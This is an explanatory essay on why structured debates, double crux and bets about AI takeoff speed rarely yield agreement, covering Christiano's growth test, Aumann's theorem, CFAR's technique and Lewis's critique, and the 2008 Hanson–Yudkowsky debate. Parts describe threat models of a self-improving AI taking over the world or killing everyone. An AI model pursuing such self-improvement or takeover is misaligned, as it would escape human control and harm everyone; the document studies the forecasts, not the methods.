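# Structured dialogues and double crux on AI takeoff, and why they rarely produce agreement

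## What takeoff is, and what counts as converging on it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. People who study advanced AI disagree about how abrupt that period will be and how much AI will have changed the world before it begins. Since 2008, some of them have tried to settle these questions through structured exchanges: public debates, edited chat logs, a workshop technique called double crux (a search for a belief on which both people's views depend), bets, and adversarial collaborations (joint studies that opponents run under rules they agree on in advance). These efforts have produced many clear statements of the dispute but little agreement.

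A timeline is a forecast of when advanced AI arrives, and takeoff speed is how quickly things change once it does. The two are separate, so somebody can expect human-level AI in 2060 and a takeoff of one week, or human-level AI in 2028 and a takeoff of ten years. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, an introductory text from a French AI safety organisation, covers this distinction.

A person's view of takeoff bears on what they think is worth doing now. Scott Alexander explained the practical stakes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. If takeoff is slow, people will see it coming and can test AI systems a little below human level and bring governments in, though no single actor will control the outcome. If it is fast, there will be little warning, researchers will have to work out how to make the AI safe before they have anything comparable to experiment on,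 and whoever builds the first such system may control everything that follows.

Four people recur in the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of fast takeoff. Robin Hanson, an economist, argued for gradual takeoff against him in a 2008 blog debate. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend), defended gradual takeoff in a February 2018 essay. Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with biological brains to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, joined the 2021 conversations. She, Christiano and Yudkowsky published one of these as a transcript.

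### The fast view and the slow view

On the fast view, takeoff is abrupt, and AI has little large-scale impact beforehand. Weaker systems will exist and may contain most of the technical ideas of the later ones, but they fall below some threshold of usefulness, so the world economy goes on much as before. In the chat log published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky compares this to the first nuclear reactor. An hour before the Chicago pile went critical, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. In 2008 he thought the climb to superintelligence could take anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one started counting. By 2021 he mainly expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until AI killed everyone more or less at once.

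On the slow view, AI has large and growing impacts before it becomes incredibly powerful. Christiano's main reason is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a merely very powerful one, which will already transform a great deal. Hanson had reached a gradual picture by comparing AI with the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies and there was no single moment of change. Hanson had a transition over decades in mind, while Christiano was thinking of years. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

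The word "slow" misleads newcomers, who take it to mean "later". A person who expects a slow takeoff may well expect AI to upend the economy earlier than a person who expects a fast one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* urges people to say "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Christiano had made a similar point in 2018, that slow takeoff means more impact, sooner. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous, because "sooner" there means sooner relative to when superintelligence comes within reach, and when that happens depends on which view is right.

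### Christiano's test

Two people who argue about whether takeoff will be "slow" can easily be arguing about different things. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration: minutes to days for fast, months or years for moderate, and decades or centuries for slow. But a duration needs a start and an end, and Daniel Kokotajlo remarked in a note for the research group AI Impacts that the criteria for takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. The people arguing lacked a way to operationalise the claim, that is, to restate it so that an observation could settle it.

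In 2018, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. In symbols, let W(t) be world output at time t, and let s be the start of the first year in which output doubles, so that W(s+1) ≥ 2W(s). Takeoff is slow if W(t+4) ≥ 2W(t) for some t with t + 4 ≤ s.

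The condition t + 4 ≤ s expresses the word "complete" by requiring the four-year doubling to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Without it, almost any takeoff would pass, because if output doubles in a single year and has not shrunk over the three years before, it has also doubled over the four years ending with that year.

World output now grows roughly 2.8% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. The test is therefore whether the world economy spends something like four years at around 19% growth on its way from 3% to 100%. Four years at the 5% that Yudkowsky expects would raise output by only 22%.

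So the test does separate the two camps. Yudkowsky was willing to argue on its terms if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days could count as a doubling of output. He called the absence of an earlier four-year doubling "massively overdetermined", which conveys near-certainty without giving a probability.

Christiano's test classifies a four-year doubling of world output followed soon afterwards by a one-year doubling as a slow takeoff, whereas Bostrom would call it moderate. Kokotajlo checked historical estimates of gross world product to see whether every doubling in n years had followed a completed doubling in 4n years or fewer, and he found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It probably also broke the pattern between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, where the records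 are sparse. Christiano had intended the factor of four to exceed any precedent. He later conceded that it did not, though he doubted the ancient figures. A fast takeoff by his test would be very rare in economic history but not without precedent.

The larger limitation is that no one can observe the result until takeoff is well under way, and if Yudkowsky is right, no one would survive to observe it. So two people who want to know today whether a conversation brought them closer to agreement can only compare their current opinions.

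### Four results a dialogue can have

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. Imagine two people, Ines and Tom, who argue about whether takeoff will be slow by Christiano's test. Before they talk, Ines's credence in a slow takeoff is 80% and Tom's is 20%, which leaves a gap of 60 percentage points. Their conversation can have any of four results:

1. Restatement: each can state the other's view in words the other accepts.
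2. Mapping: both agree on what they disagree about.
3. Movement: at least one person's credence changes.
4. Convergence: the gap between the two credences shrinks.

People often fail to restate each other's views accurately, even though it sounds easy. Christiano's essay described the fast view as one on which growth accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky answered that this failed to engage with his real view, on which growth never reaches 3,000% because everyone is dead. Even if Ines and Tom can restate each other's views, their credences can still be 80% and 20%.

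Mapping goes further. Suppose they discover that their disagreement depends almost entirely on one claim, that firms will put AI to work throughout the economy years before any AI can do research unaided. Both put the chance of a slow takeoff at 90% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. Ines's 80% forecast then implies that she gives the claim a probability of 87.5%, because 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8. By the same arithmetic, Tom gives it 12.5%. They now know where their 60-point gap comes from, but neither has changed their forecast. The benefit comes only if evidence later settles the claim, when both should move to 90% if it is true or 10% if it is false.

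Changes of mind are easy to mistake for convergence. Ines might drop to 70% because Tom raised a difficulty she had not thought of, while Tom drops to 10% because Ines's best argument was weaker than he had feared. Both could honestly report that the conversation changed their mind, but the gap between them is still 60 points. If Tom had instead gone up to 25%, the gap would have shrunk to 45 points, which would count as convergence.

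Not every one of the four results depends on the one before it. Convergence requires movement, but Ines could drop to 50% out of politeness, or because of something she read in the news that week, without understanding Tom any better. To credit a dialogue with convergence, one needs both people's credences on the same question, before and after, and some reason to think the dialogue made the difference. People can also converge on a wrong answer. If Ines comes down to Tom's 20% and world output then doubles in four years, with no one-year doubling before it, their shared estimate will have been mistaken.

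### Aumann's agreement theorem

Many of the people in these debates knew of a mathematical reason to expect honest talk to end in convergence. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same priors (their credences before seeing the evidence in question), and their posteriors for some event (their credences after seeing it) are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal.

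"Common knowledge" has a stricter meaning here than in everyday speech. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. If Ines reads on Tom's blog that his credence is 20%, and he doesn't know she has read it, she knows his credence but it isn't common knowledge between them. It plausibly would be if he told her in person.

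The same invented numbers show why the result holds. Ines and Tom both begin at 50% on slow takeoff, and each then studies evidence the other never sees. Ines's evidence is four times as likely if takeoff is slow as if it is fast, so she moves to 80%. Tom's is four times as likely if takeoff is fast, so he moves to 20%. They then tell each other their numbers. Each knows where the other started and that the other reasons correctly, so Ines can work out from Tom's 20% how strong his evidence is without hearing what it is. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, they cancel exactly, and both people should return to 50%. To stay at 80%, Ines would have to treat Tom's evidence as worthless just because he found it.

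Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson write in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (quoted on Econlib) that another person's opinion is a summary of everything that person knows, powerful enough to remove any difference of opinion that comes from differing information. On this account, Ines and Tom could skip restatement and mapping and converge by trading numbers.

The example fails without the common prior. If Ines had started at 80% and Tom at 20%, with no private evidence on either side, they would learn nothing about takeoff from hearing each other's figures, and the theorem would give neither of them a reason to move. The one-sentence statement of the theorem also leaves out some conditions. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman identified four. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that each updates on it by the standard rule of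 conditional probability, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood. He showed with counterexamples that natural weakenings of any one of these can leave two people in disagreement even when they share a prior and have full common knowledge of each other's credences. His everyday examples are scientists who have argued in person and in print for decades and jurors at the end of a long trial, who know each other's opinions as well as anyone can and still disagree, though few of us would call them irrational.

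It is hard to establish how far the theorem shaped what people expected from the takeoff debates. The clearest case is Hanson, who had written with Cowen that, according to well-known theory, honest disagreement is impossible. The theorem was also familiar on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the later argument, and LessWrong Wiki's *Aumann's agreement theorem* states it and lists blog posts to read. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran the workshops, Duncan Sabien names the theorem among the concepts underlying the technique. But he was more cautious than the theorem might have allowed. He counts a pair as having won when both people agree to the same if-then statements, which is mapping, and expects a shared posterior only in "the best of all possible worlds".

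## The double-crux technique and the dispute over it

Sabien described the goal of a double crux as agreement on some if-then statements, and he gave a procedure for reaching it. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was already teaching the technique at its workshops when it hired him in October 2015. In an account on CFAR's website, he lists himself, Julia Galef, Kenzi Amodei, Andrew Critch, Eli Tyre and Anna Salamon among the people who experimented with it, and he warns that they were still changing the details.

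Double crux was meant to fix arguments in which people only trade conclusions. Some people repeat their conclusion more loudly, some decide that anyone who disagrees must be stupid or biased, and some agree to disagree, which saves the friendship but leaves neither person closer to knowing who is right. Sabien also thought that ordinary argument wastes a lot of effort. You spend most of it guessing which of the other person's beliefs support the rest, while they have every reason not to tell you, and you can easily spend ten minutes proving a point that could never have changed their mind. People know the structure of their own beliefs best, so it would take less effort if each of them said which beliefs, if disproved, would change their conclusion.

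### The procedure

Sabien lists four things that both people need to bring:

- humility, meaning that each can seriously entertain the thought that they are the one who is wrong
- good faith, the assumption that the other person has reasons and that you would probably believe much the same if you had seen what they have seen
- confidence that a well-defined question has a true answer, even where nobody could ever find it (his example is the number of grasshoppers alive at this moment)
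- curiosity about the truth, or at least about what the other person thinks

CFAR lectured on humility and good faith and hoped that participants would pick up the other two from the atmosphere of the workshop.

Suppose you believe A, that middle-school pupils should wear uniforms, and your partner believes the opposite. You both look for a statement B that you also disagree about. You would give up A if you found out that B was false, and your partner would accept A if they found out that B was true. In Sabien's example, B is the claim that uniforms soften class distinctions because rich and poor pupils can no longer judge each other by their clothes. Your partner regards this as "optimistic bullshit". B should be closer than A to something you can observe. If it isn't close enough, you look for a C that B depends on, and then a D, until you reach something you can look up or test.

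The procedure has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%, as well as a flat contradiction.
2. Operationalise it. Define the terms and pick a particular case: whether you should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday is easier to discuss than whether you should be more outgoing.
3. Seek double cruxes. Each person lists their own cruxes and the two compare lists, or they search together by saying what would make them stop believing their claims.
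4. Resonate. Both imagine B settled one way and then the other, and check whether their view of A would really change.
5. Repeat.

The third step is the hard one, and Sabien admitted that CFAR's teaching was weakest there. There was "some form of magic in the search for cruxes" that the instructors had not pinned down, but they did have practical advice. They suggested that someone who gets nowhere by asking why they believe something describe the better world they expect uniforms to bring, and see which part of the description they would defend. They advised partners to write down their cruxes before hearing each other's, and to keep the current wording of each claim on paper so that nobody could quietly change it. If neither partner has a single crux and each has something like eight partial ones, any five of which would be enough, the advice was to say so and carry on in whatever way seems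 best.

Sabien thinks finding B is worth celebrating even before either of you knows whether B is true, because you have stopped disagreeing about how the world works. You both now hold that schools should have uniforms if uniforms soften class distinctions, and should not if they don't. Only a question of fact remains, and you both want the answer.

### What a crux is worth

Probabilities show how much depends on the kind of crux two people find. Let X be "takeoff will be fast", and let C be "an AI will be able to do AI research unaided before AI has spread through most of the economy". Ann gives C a probability of 80%. She would put X at 95% if C were true and at 20% if it were false. Bob gives C only 10%, and he would put X at 60% if C were true and at 5% if it were false. Their present credences in a fast takeoff follow:

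Ann: P(X) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80

Bob: P(X) = 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105

C is a double crux by Sabien's definition because learning whether it is true could move either of them across even odds. Ann would fall from 80% to 20% if C turned out false, and Bob would rise from 10.5% to 60% if it turned out true.

The gap between Ann and Bob is 0.695, and finding C doesn't change it. Settling whether C is true would shrink the gap to 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 if C is true, or 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 if C is false. Some gap remains either way because Ann and Bob also disagree about what would follow from C. In the earlier example, Ines and Tom agreed exactly about what followed, so evidence could have brought them to full agreement.

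Now suppose Ann and Bob have the same credences in C as before, but C matters less to their views on X. Ann would put X at 82% if C were true and 72% if it were false, while Bob would put it at 15% and 10%. Their overall credences in X would still be 80% and 10.5%, but settling C would hardly narrow the gap between them.

| | Strong crux | Weak crux |
|---|---|---|
| Gap now | 0.695 | 0.695 |
| Gap if C proves true | 0.35 | 0.67 |
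| Gap if C proves false | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Gap that Ann expects | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Gap that Bob expects | 0.17 | 0.625 |

The last two rows average the two outcomes, weighted by each person's credence in C. With the strong crux, Ann expects more than half of the gap to disappear. With the weak one, she expects about 5% of it to disappear, and Bob expects about 10%.

Ann and Bob disagree about C equally sharply in both cases, 80% against 10%, so two people who look for the claim they disagree about most could easily spend an afternoon on a weak crux. A crux's strength depends on how much each person's credence in fast takeoff would differ between C being true and C being false. That difference is 75 points for Ann and 55 for Bob with the strong crux, and 10 and 5 with the weak one. It also determines how much an argument about C can achieve before any evidence arrives. If Ann raises Bob's credence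 in C by ten points, his credence in fast takeoff moves by five and a half points in the strong case and half a point in the weak one.

Sabien's "resonate" step is meant to catch weak cruxes, but it relies on people predicting their own reactions. Sabien acknowledges in the handbook that you may settle B and then find that your belief in A hasn't changed. In the adversarial collaboration among forecasters, covered in a later section, researchers asked for the probabilities and measured the strength of the cruxes directly.

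The strong case also shows why a good double crux can feel like a breakthrough to both people at once. Each can sincerely look forward to convergence because each expects the other to move. Ann's credence is 80% now, so she expects it to be 80% on average after C is settled, but she expects Bob's to rise to 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49. Bob likewise expects no change in his own credence on average, and expects Ann's to fall to 27.5%.

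### Lewis's objection that double cruxes are rare

Gregory Lewis (2017) made the most thorough critique in *Contra double crux*, posted on LessWrong that October. He argued that double cruxes seldom exist. His own beliefs about whether God exists, or whether Britain should raise its top rate of income tax, rest on many considerations, some for and some against. If someone persuaded him that the problem of evil is no argument against God, he would still be fairly sceptical. If he persuaded a believer that it is a good argument, the believer would probably have other grounds for faith. He thought it would be a remarkable coincidence for two people to disagree because of a single consideration, and the same one.

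Suppose Ann reached her 80% differently, starting from even odds and adding five independent pieces of evidence, each about 1.32 times as likely if takeoff is fast as if it is slow. Together they raise the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If one piece proved worthless, she would drop to about 75%. If it pointed just as strongly the other way, she would still be at 70%. So none of the five is a crux, although each is a fair reason for her view.

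Double crux is harder still because the two people must share a crux. In the discussion that followed, one commenter supposed that a person has a crux about a third of the time. If the two people's cruxes were independent, both would have one in roughly a tenth of disagreements, and the commenter would be surprised if they shared a crux in more than about 5%.

Eli Tyre, who had worked on the technique more than anyone else at CFAR over the previous year, broadly agreed with the critique but not with this part of it. He thought that a long list of reasons can hide a single crux. For example, he has many reasons to believe that the acceleration due to gravity is about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks, school experiments and his general trust in science. If he learned that he was standing on the Moon, those reasons would be as good as before but would no longer matter, because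 their relevance depends on the assumption that he is on Earth. People rarely mention such assumptions because they take them for granted. He thought that many stubborn disagreements are like this, with two people who accept the same evidence but disagree about which of it is relevant.

His real cases were more modest. Two people arguing about open borders discovered that one of them expected migration to the United States to be about the same with or without border restrictions. They settled that point with published statistics and a rough calculation. In another case, which he partly fictionalised, someone conceded every argument about the damage from climate change but still didn't care about cutting emissions. This person turned out to think things were already so bad that only geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) could help.

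A takeoff dispute could have a hidden assumption of this kind. Hanson's case for gradual takeoff relied on the history of economic growth. Someone who thinks we can learn little from this history about machines that improve themselves can accept all his figures without changing their mind. Whether the history is relevant would be a better crux than any particular figure, but it is a question about what counts as evidence, and neither side could look up the answer the way the pair arguing about migration did. Tyre admitted that cruxes might only seem common to him because he was looking for them.

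Sabien defended the technique on different grounds. He thought most people who give twenty reasons for a view switched sides rather suddenly because of one, instead of carefully weighing all twenty. They collected the other nineteen afterwards, partly because a longer list is more impressive. Double crux finds the reason that changed their minds. He therefore expected people who try hard to weigh evidence, such as regular LessWrong readers, to get less out of the technique than the average workshop participant.

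Lewis thought this consequence counted against the technique. If careful people seldom have cruxes, then finding that you have one suggests you may be giving a single consideration too much weight, and the sensible next step is to ask whether experts also think the question depends on it. Two people who settle a shared crux without doing so may end up agreeing, more confident, and further from the truth. Most people who argue publicly about takeoff have thought about it for years and have many considerations on each side, so by Sabien's own account they are among the least promising people to try double crux on.

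### One-sided cruxes and the limits on confidence

Even when one person has a crux, the other may not share it. Lewis had a bet with Carl Shulman about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was doing good research. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially about the institute if he lost, but he thought Shulman might well keep his favourable view after losing, because it rested on other evidence.

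Tyre granted this. The CFAR class already taught that people often fail to find a double crux and can make progress with a single one, and he used one-sided methods far more often, partly because they require nothing from the other person. But he thought that two people who do settle a double crux have the advantage of ending up with the same underlying picture as well as the same conclusion.

Resolving a one-sided crux can greatly narrow a disagreement or widen it. Suppose Ann has the strong version of C and Bob the weak one. If C is false, Ann falls to 20% and Bob is at 10%, leaving a gap of only 10 percentage points. If C is true, Ann rises to 95% while Bob only reaches 15%, so the gap grows from 69.5 to 80 points, even though both have responded to the evidence exactly as they said they would.

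Lewis also argues that nobody should be more confident of a belief than of its least likely crux. Read strictly, a crux for a belief B is another belief, C, without which you would not hold B. B therefore cannot be true when C is false, so P(B) ≤ P(C). Suppose someone is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, gives as their crux that it would cause a recession, and thinks a recession 60% likely. By their own account the tax rise would not be bad without a recession, so they can consistently be at most 60% sure that it is bad.

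They can avoid the contradiction by admitting that the recession was never a strict crux. If they think the tax rise is certain to be bad with a recession and 75% likely to be bad without one, their credence that it is bad is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.90. But then the recession is an important consideration rather than a crux, because they would still oppose the tax rise without it.

Having several strict cruxes lowers the limit on confidence further. One of Sabien's colleagues at CFAR had written that a typical belief has many cruxes, giving the example of Ron, who favours a higher top rate of tax. Ron would change his mind if he stopped believing any one of three things: that Britain is too unequal, that the rise would do little economic harm, or that extra government spending does some good. Lewis pointed out that Ron needs all three to be true. If he gives each a probability of 80% and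 they are independent, he can be at most 0.8³, or about 51%, confident that the tax should rise. Few people with three good reasons for a political opinion feel that unsure of it, and Lewis took this as a sign that the reasons are not strict cruxes.

CFAR's defenders replied that nobody uses the concept so strictly and that being a crux is a matter of degree. If your belief rests on twelve factors, they said, you can still discuss the one that would shift you most. This is a reasonable answer, and it fits Ann and Bob's numbers, since neither of them has a strict crux. Lewis accepted the practice but objected that English already had words for it, such as "strong consideration", and that the new word encouraged people to look for decisive reasons where there were only good ones.

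The value of the if-then statements that Sabien counts as progress depends on the kind of crux. With a strict crux, they hold without exception. With Ann and Bob's crux, they are probabilistic, and the two disagree on the probabilities. With a weak crux, they are hardly worth agreeing on.

### What good philosophers do

Lewis recommended a different procedure, which he had seen very able philosophers use. When they notice that their credences differ, each offers the considerations that most influence their own credence. They rank these by how much discussing each one is likely to change somebody's credence, then work down the list, moving on when a topic stops being productive. No single consideration has to be enough to change either person's mind, and the two sides can take turns with entirely different ones.

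The ranking also changes which topics come up. A utilitarian and a deontologist (someone who judges acts by duties and rules more than by consequences) can see that their moral theories are a double crux for many practical questions, such as euthanasia. But neither is likely to give up a moral theory in one conversation, so they discuss something on which one of them might change their mind. Lewis added that they know when to stop. When someone raises an important consideration that is new to him, he often finds it better to go away and read about it.

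Sabien thought that this list overlapped with double crux by about 85%, while Lewis put it at 25%. They differed because Sabien counted all the habits that CFAR taught along with the technique, whereas Lewis meant only the search for a shared crux and argued that the other habits would do as much good without it. Sabien replied that teaching the habits directly had not worked. People became collaborative and open-minded when he told them to look for cruxes, but not when he simply told them to be that way. He also thought the comparison with philosophers was unfair, because it was like comparing students in an afternoon martial arts class with black belts who had ten years' practice. He thought an hour or two of teaching and practice would be well worthwhile if it gave a third of people between 5% and 25% of the philosophers' skill.

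These claims are about teaching, and they could be right even if Lewis is right about how often shared cruxes exist. Tyre came close to this view. He wrote that most of the value came from using parts of the technique in ordinary conversation, such as asking what would change your own mind, and that the greatest benefit of the class was that people who had taken it shared the word "crux".

He also said the complete technique works best for disputes about "what we should do" between two people with similar goals. The CFAR colleague who had written about Ron gave similar examples, such as two founders deciding whether to spend most of their effort on the product, or housemates disagreeing about whether a dinner party needs music. In these cases, the two people know most of the facts that matter between them, and they will find out fairly soon whether they chose well. Disputes about takeoff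 speed involve forecasting something without a close precedent, and the people in them often have no joint decision to make.

### Evidence on whether it works

CFAR compared the technique with an alternative at one workshop. Tyre and Lauren Lee taught double crux to half of the participants in the usual way, while Sabien discussed with the other half how truth-seeking conversations go wrong and what a good one looks like. The double-crux group did "noticeably better" when participants later tried to resolve intellectual disagreements. Sabien reported this in a comment, without saying how many people took part, how he assigned them to the halves or how anyone judged the results, and the two groups had different teachers. He also noted, as a confounding factor, that only the double-crux group was told to turn disagreements into concrete observations or predictions. That instruction may be what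 helped, in which case the search for a shared crux added nothing.

CFAR collected more detailed figures from its classes. Participants paired off, found something to disagree about and tried to double crux for about twenty minutes, with staff on hand to help. On a form they filled in afterward, 49% of 124 people answered "yes" when asked whether they and their partner had found a double crux (the other choices were "no", "sort of" and "almost"). Participants rated the value of the conversation at 7.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10.

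Sabien had said in the same discussion that he would value the technique highly if people could find double cruxes in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and would lean towards giving up on it at 10% to 25%. The 49% is in the upper range and about ten times the sceptical commenter's 5%.

But the two numbers may not measure the same thing. The participants chose their own topics, had just heard a lecture on what to look for and had an instructor nearby, and nobody checked whether what they found was a crux for both of them. The ratings also suggest that finding a double crux was not what made the conversations good, since they were more strongly associated with having something worth arguing about. People who found a double crux rated the conversation 8.08 on average, compared with 7.56 for those who did not, while those who had easily found an interesting disagreement rated it 8.14, compared with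 7.08 for those who had struggled. Participants were also not asked for their credences before or after. The figure is therefore evidence that participants thought they had mapped their disagreements, but it doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

Lewis suggested a simple check on whether such cruxes are real, which was to ask people who know the technique for some of their beliefs, the cruxes behind them, and their confidence in each. If the cruxes are strict, nobody should be more confident of a belief than of its crux. He expected people to break this rule in at least a quarter of cases, and offered a bet on it at five to one in his opponents' favour. Tyre had offered him a different bet, on how closely the best future method for resolving disagreements would resemble double crux, but Lewis declined it. Tyre wouldn't take even odds on a close resemblance but might have taken three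 to one. Lewis's check would be easy to run on people who argue about takeoff, since it takes only two probabilities per belief.

CFAR's confidence in double crux came mostly from experience. Sabien said that several hundred people had learned it at workshops, or well over a thousand counting short courses elsewhere, and that more of them had found it useful than had struggled with it. He was distressed that critics ignored this. Tyre had seen the technique resolve disagreements completely, though in most of the cases he could recall, both people worked at CFAR.

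Lewis, who had worked in public health, answered that he had to give participants' testimonials as little weight as he would give a chiropractor's. The people judging the technique had invented it, and CFAR's income and reputation depended on good results. Participants had often paid thousands of dollars in fees and travel and would not enjoy concluding that they had wasted the money. They had also spent several days in pleasant company. All of this could have made the testimonials too favourable without anyone lying. Sabien had invited sceptics to try a double crux with him in public and said that nobody had accepted. Lewis declined because, he said, if hundreds of satisfied participants had not persuaded him, one more should not, even if he was that participant.

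He is right that this kind of evidence would look much the same whether the search for cruxes worked or the benefit came entirely from the good company. Sabien's handbook chapter supports Lewis's point, since it says that the extension of these ideas to disagreements of all kinds "has yet to receive formal study". CFAR was still running workshops in 2025, and a participant's account, *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, cites a 2015 survey in which 135 people answered questions before and after attending. The survey found significant changes in many areas of well-being, personality, behaviour and productivity, but it covers the workshop as a whole, so it cannot show what double crux contributed. Raemon observed in *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* that the technique had hardly spread beyond people close to CFAR, most of whom had learned it by word of mouth.

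At least one public double crux has a written account. Sarah Constantin and John Salvatier held it at a reunion of CFAR alumni, and she described it in *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"*. Salvatier thought that one of her blog posts undervalued the intellectual side of the rationalist community, the circle of people around LessWrong and CFAR. Constantin cared about intellectual work but doubted that the community's projects were getting anywhere, so they looked at one of his, an attempt to work out what creative thinking consists of and how to improve it. She pointed out that he had no papers or write-ups. He replied that most of the value comes from the informal stage, when you play with an idea before trying to produce anything. After some discussion, she came to agree with him on that point.

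Constantin and Salvatier disagreed about whether projects like his were making progress. Constantin called this their double crux, and accepted that if people in the community really were finding ways to think better, it would be important to support them. In the session, they mapped their disagreement and made some progress on one subsidiary point, but the main disagreement stayed open. Lewis doubted that they had found a double crux, because one successful project might not have changed Constantin's mind about the community, and Salvatier might still have thought the community a good place to start another project if his had failed. One audience member said that watching had taught them more about the technique than any article. Another noted that the two could have changed each other's minds without addressing the points that mattered to that viewer.

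The takeoff debates have always had readers, but a double crux is specific to the two people who find it. If Ann and Bob discover that their whole disagreement depends on when AI can do research unaided, a reader who doubts fast takeoff because factories take time to build learns why Ann and Bob disagree, but very little about whether to change their own mind.

People who tried the technique and gave up on it reported other problems. One had twice started with a concrete practical question and ended up stuck on how to add up different people's welfare, even though both participants were utilitarians. Others told him this was a success, because he now knew where the disagreement lay. A reader of Sabien's chapter described an argument with its details changed, presenting it as a dispute between people who knew no medicine about whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They searched their own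 beliefs for something testable when they should have opened a textbook. CFAR's written steps do end in research or an experiment where one is possible, but the search for cruxes begins with what two people already believe. Some of the facts that would settle a disagreement about takeoff may not exist yet, so the participants could not look them up.

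## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008 and its sequels

People had publicly argued about AI takeoff for years before CFAR began teaching double crux. In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then shared the blog Overcoming Bias, debated whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would take over the world, which they called "foom". They mostly took turns, posting every day or two and commenting under each other's posts. They had no moderator and had not agreed on a question, a length or a way to finish.

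The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected the posts in a free book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson wrote 27 of the debate's 55 chapters, Yudkowsky wrote 25, and guests Carl Shulman and James Miller wrote the other three. With later additions, including a transcript of a live debate in 2011, the book runs to 730 pages. Haggstrom (2013), writing on his blog, found both men open to the possibility that they were wrong.

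### What each man claimed

Hanson opened by imagining a company, UberTool, that plans to secretly use its tools to make better tools until it can take over the world. He then pointed to Douglas Engelbart, who had come close to trying this in real life. In 1962, Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

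Hanson expected the same of AI. He distinguished a system's architecture, its most basic and least replaceable features, from its content, the many small pieces that developers can add or swap. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers share it, then the whole AI industry may grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. He thought history suggested watching for a transition, lasting several years, to economic growth a hundred or a thousand times faster, which is quicker than the decades-long transition that later summaries attribute to him. He thought the transition would probably come through "ems", software copies of human brains, and guessed that an economy of ems would double in size every week to month.

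Yudkowsky argued that AI would differ from earlier sources of improvement because it could improve itself. Natural selection produced cats and human beings, but cats did not redesign natural selection. Human brains produced science, but the brain has hardly changed since the invention of farming. An AI that understood its own design could rewrite the part of itself that makes the improvements. This would achieve nothing until the AI reached some level of ability. After that, each improvement would make the next one easier, and the AI's abilities would rise sharply until it reached the limits of its hardware.

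He illustrated this with a simplified model of the computer industry. Suppose chip speed doubles after every eighteen months of research. If the researchers are software running on those chips, the first doubling takes eighteen calendar months, but they then think twice as fast and need only nine for the next. The one after that takes four and a half, and so on. These times add up to 36 months, by which point there have been infinitely many doublings.

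The continuous version replaces the steps with an equation. Let y be the amount of time the researchers have experienced, and let e^y be the speed of the chips after that much research. Human researchers experience ordinary time, so y = t and speed grows exponentially. Researchers who run on their own chips experience time at the speed of the chips:

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

Here C is a constant, and y goes to infinity when t reaches C. Yudkowsky meant the model to show how much the shape of a growth curve changes when research output speeds up the researchers. He called it unrealistic and didn't believe in infinite computation.

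Hanson replied that you can get runaway growth on paper by choosing two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. In a real economy, dozens of factors help one another grow, and the total usually still grows exponentially. The two also disagreed about what "recursive" meant. Hanson took it to describe any loop in which X and Y help each other grow. Yudkowsky used it to compare two versions of a system, one whose output hardly affects its own speed and one whose output affects it tremendously. Hanson asked where "tremendous" began, and the comments printed in the book end there.

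### Two accounts of the main disagreement

On 7 December, tired of a discussion that had taken longer than he had planned, Hanson tried to sum up. He wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", meaning whether one project could get vastly ahead of all the others. He thought this depended on how powerful architecture is and how quickly people can find insights about it. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold, which he thought was "nowhere near enough" to take over the world.

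Yudkowsky gave his own account the next day. He thought Hanson's models were full of opaque agents who behaved like humans but were cheaper to make. He wrote of his own approach, "In my world, you look inside the black box." He argued that the small difference in design between chimpanzee and human brains had transformed the planet, and he could not believe that much larger changes to minds would leave an economy that still worked in familiar ways.

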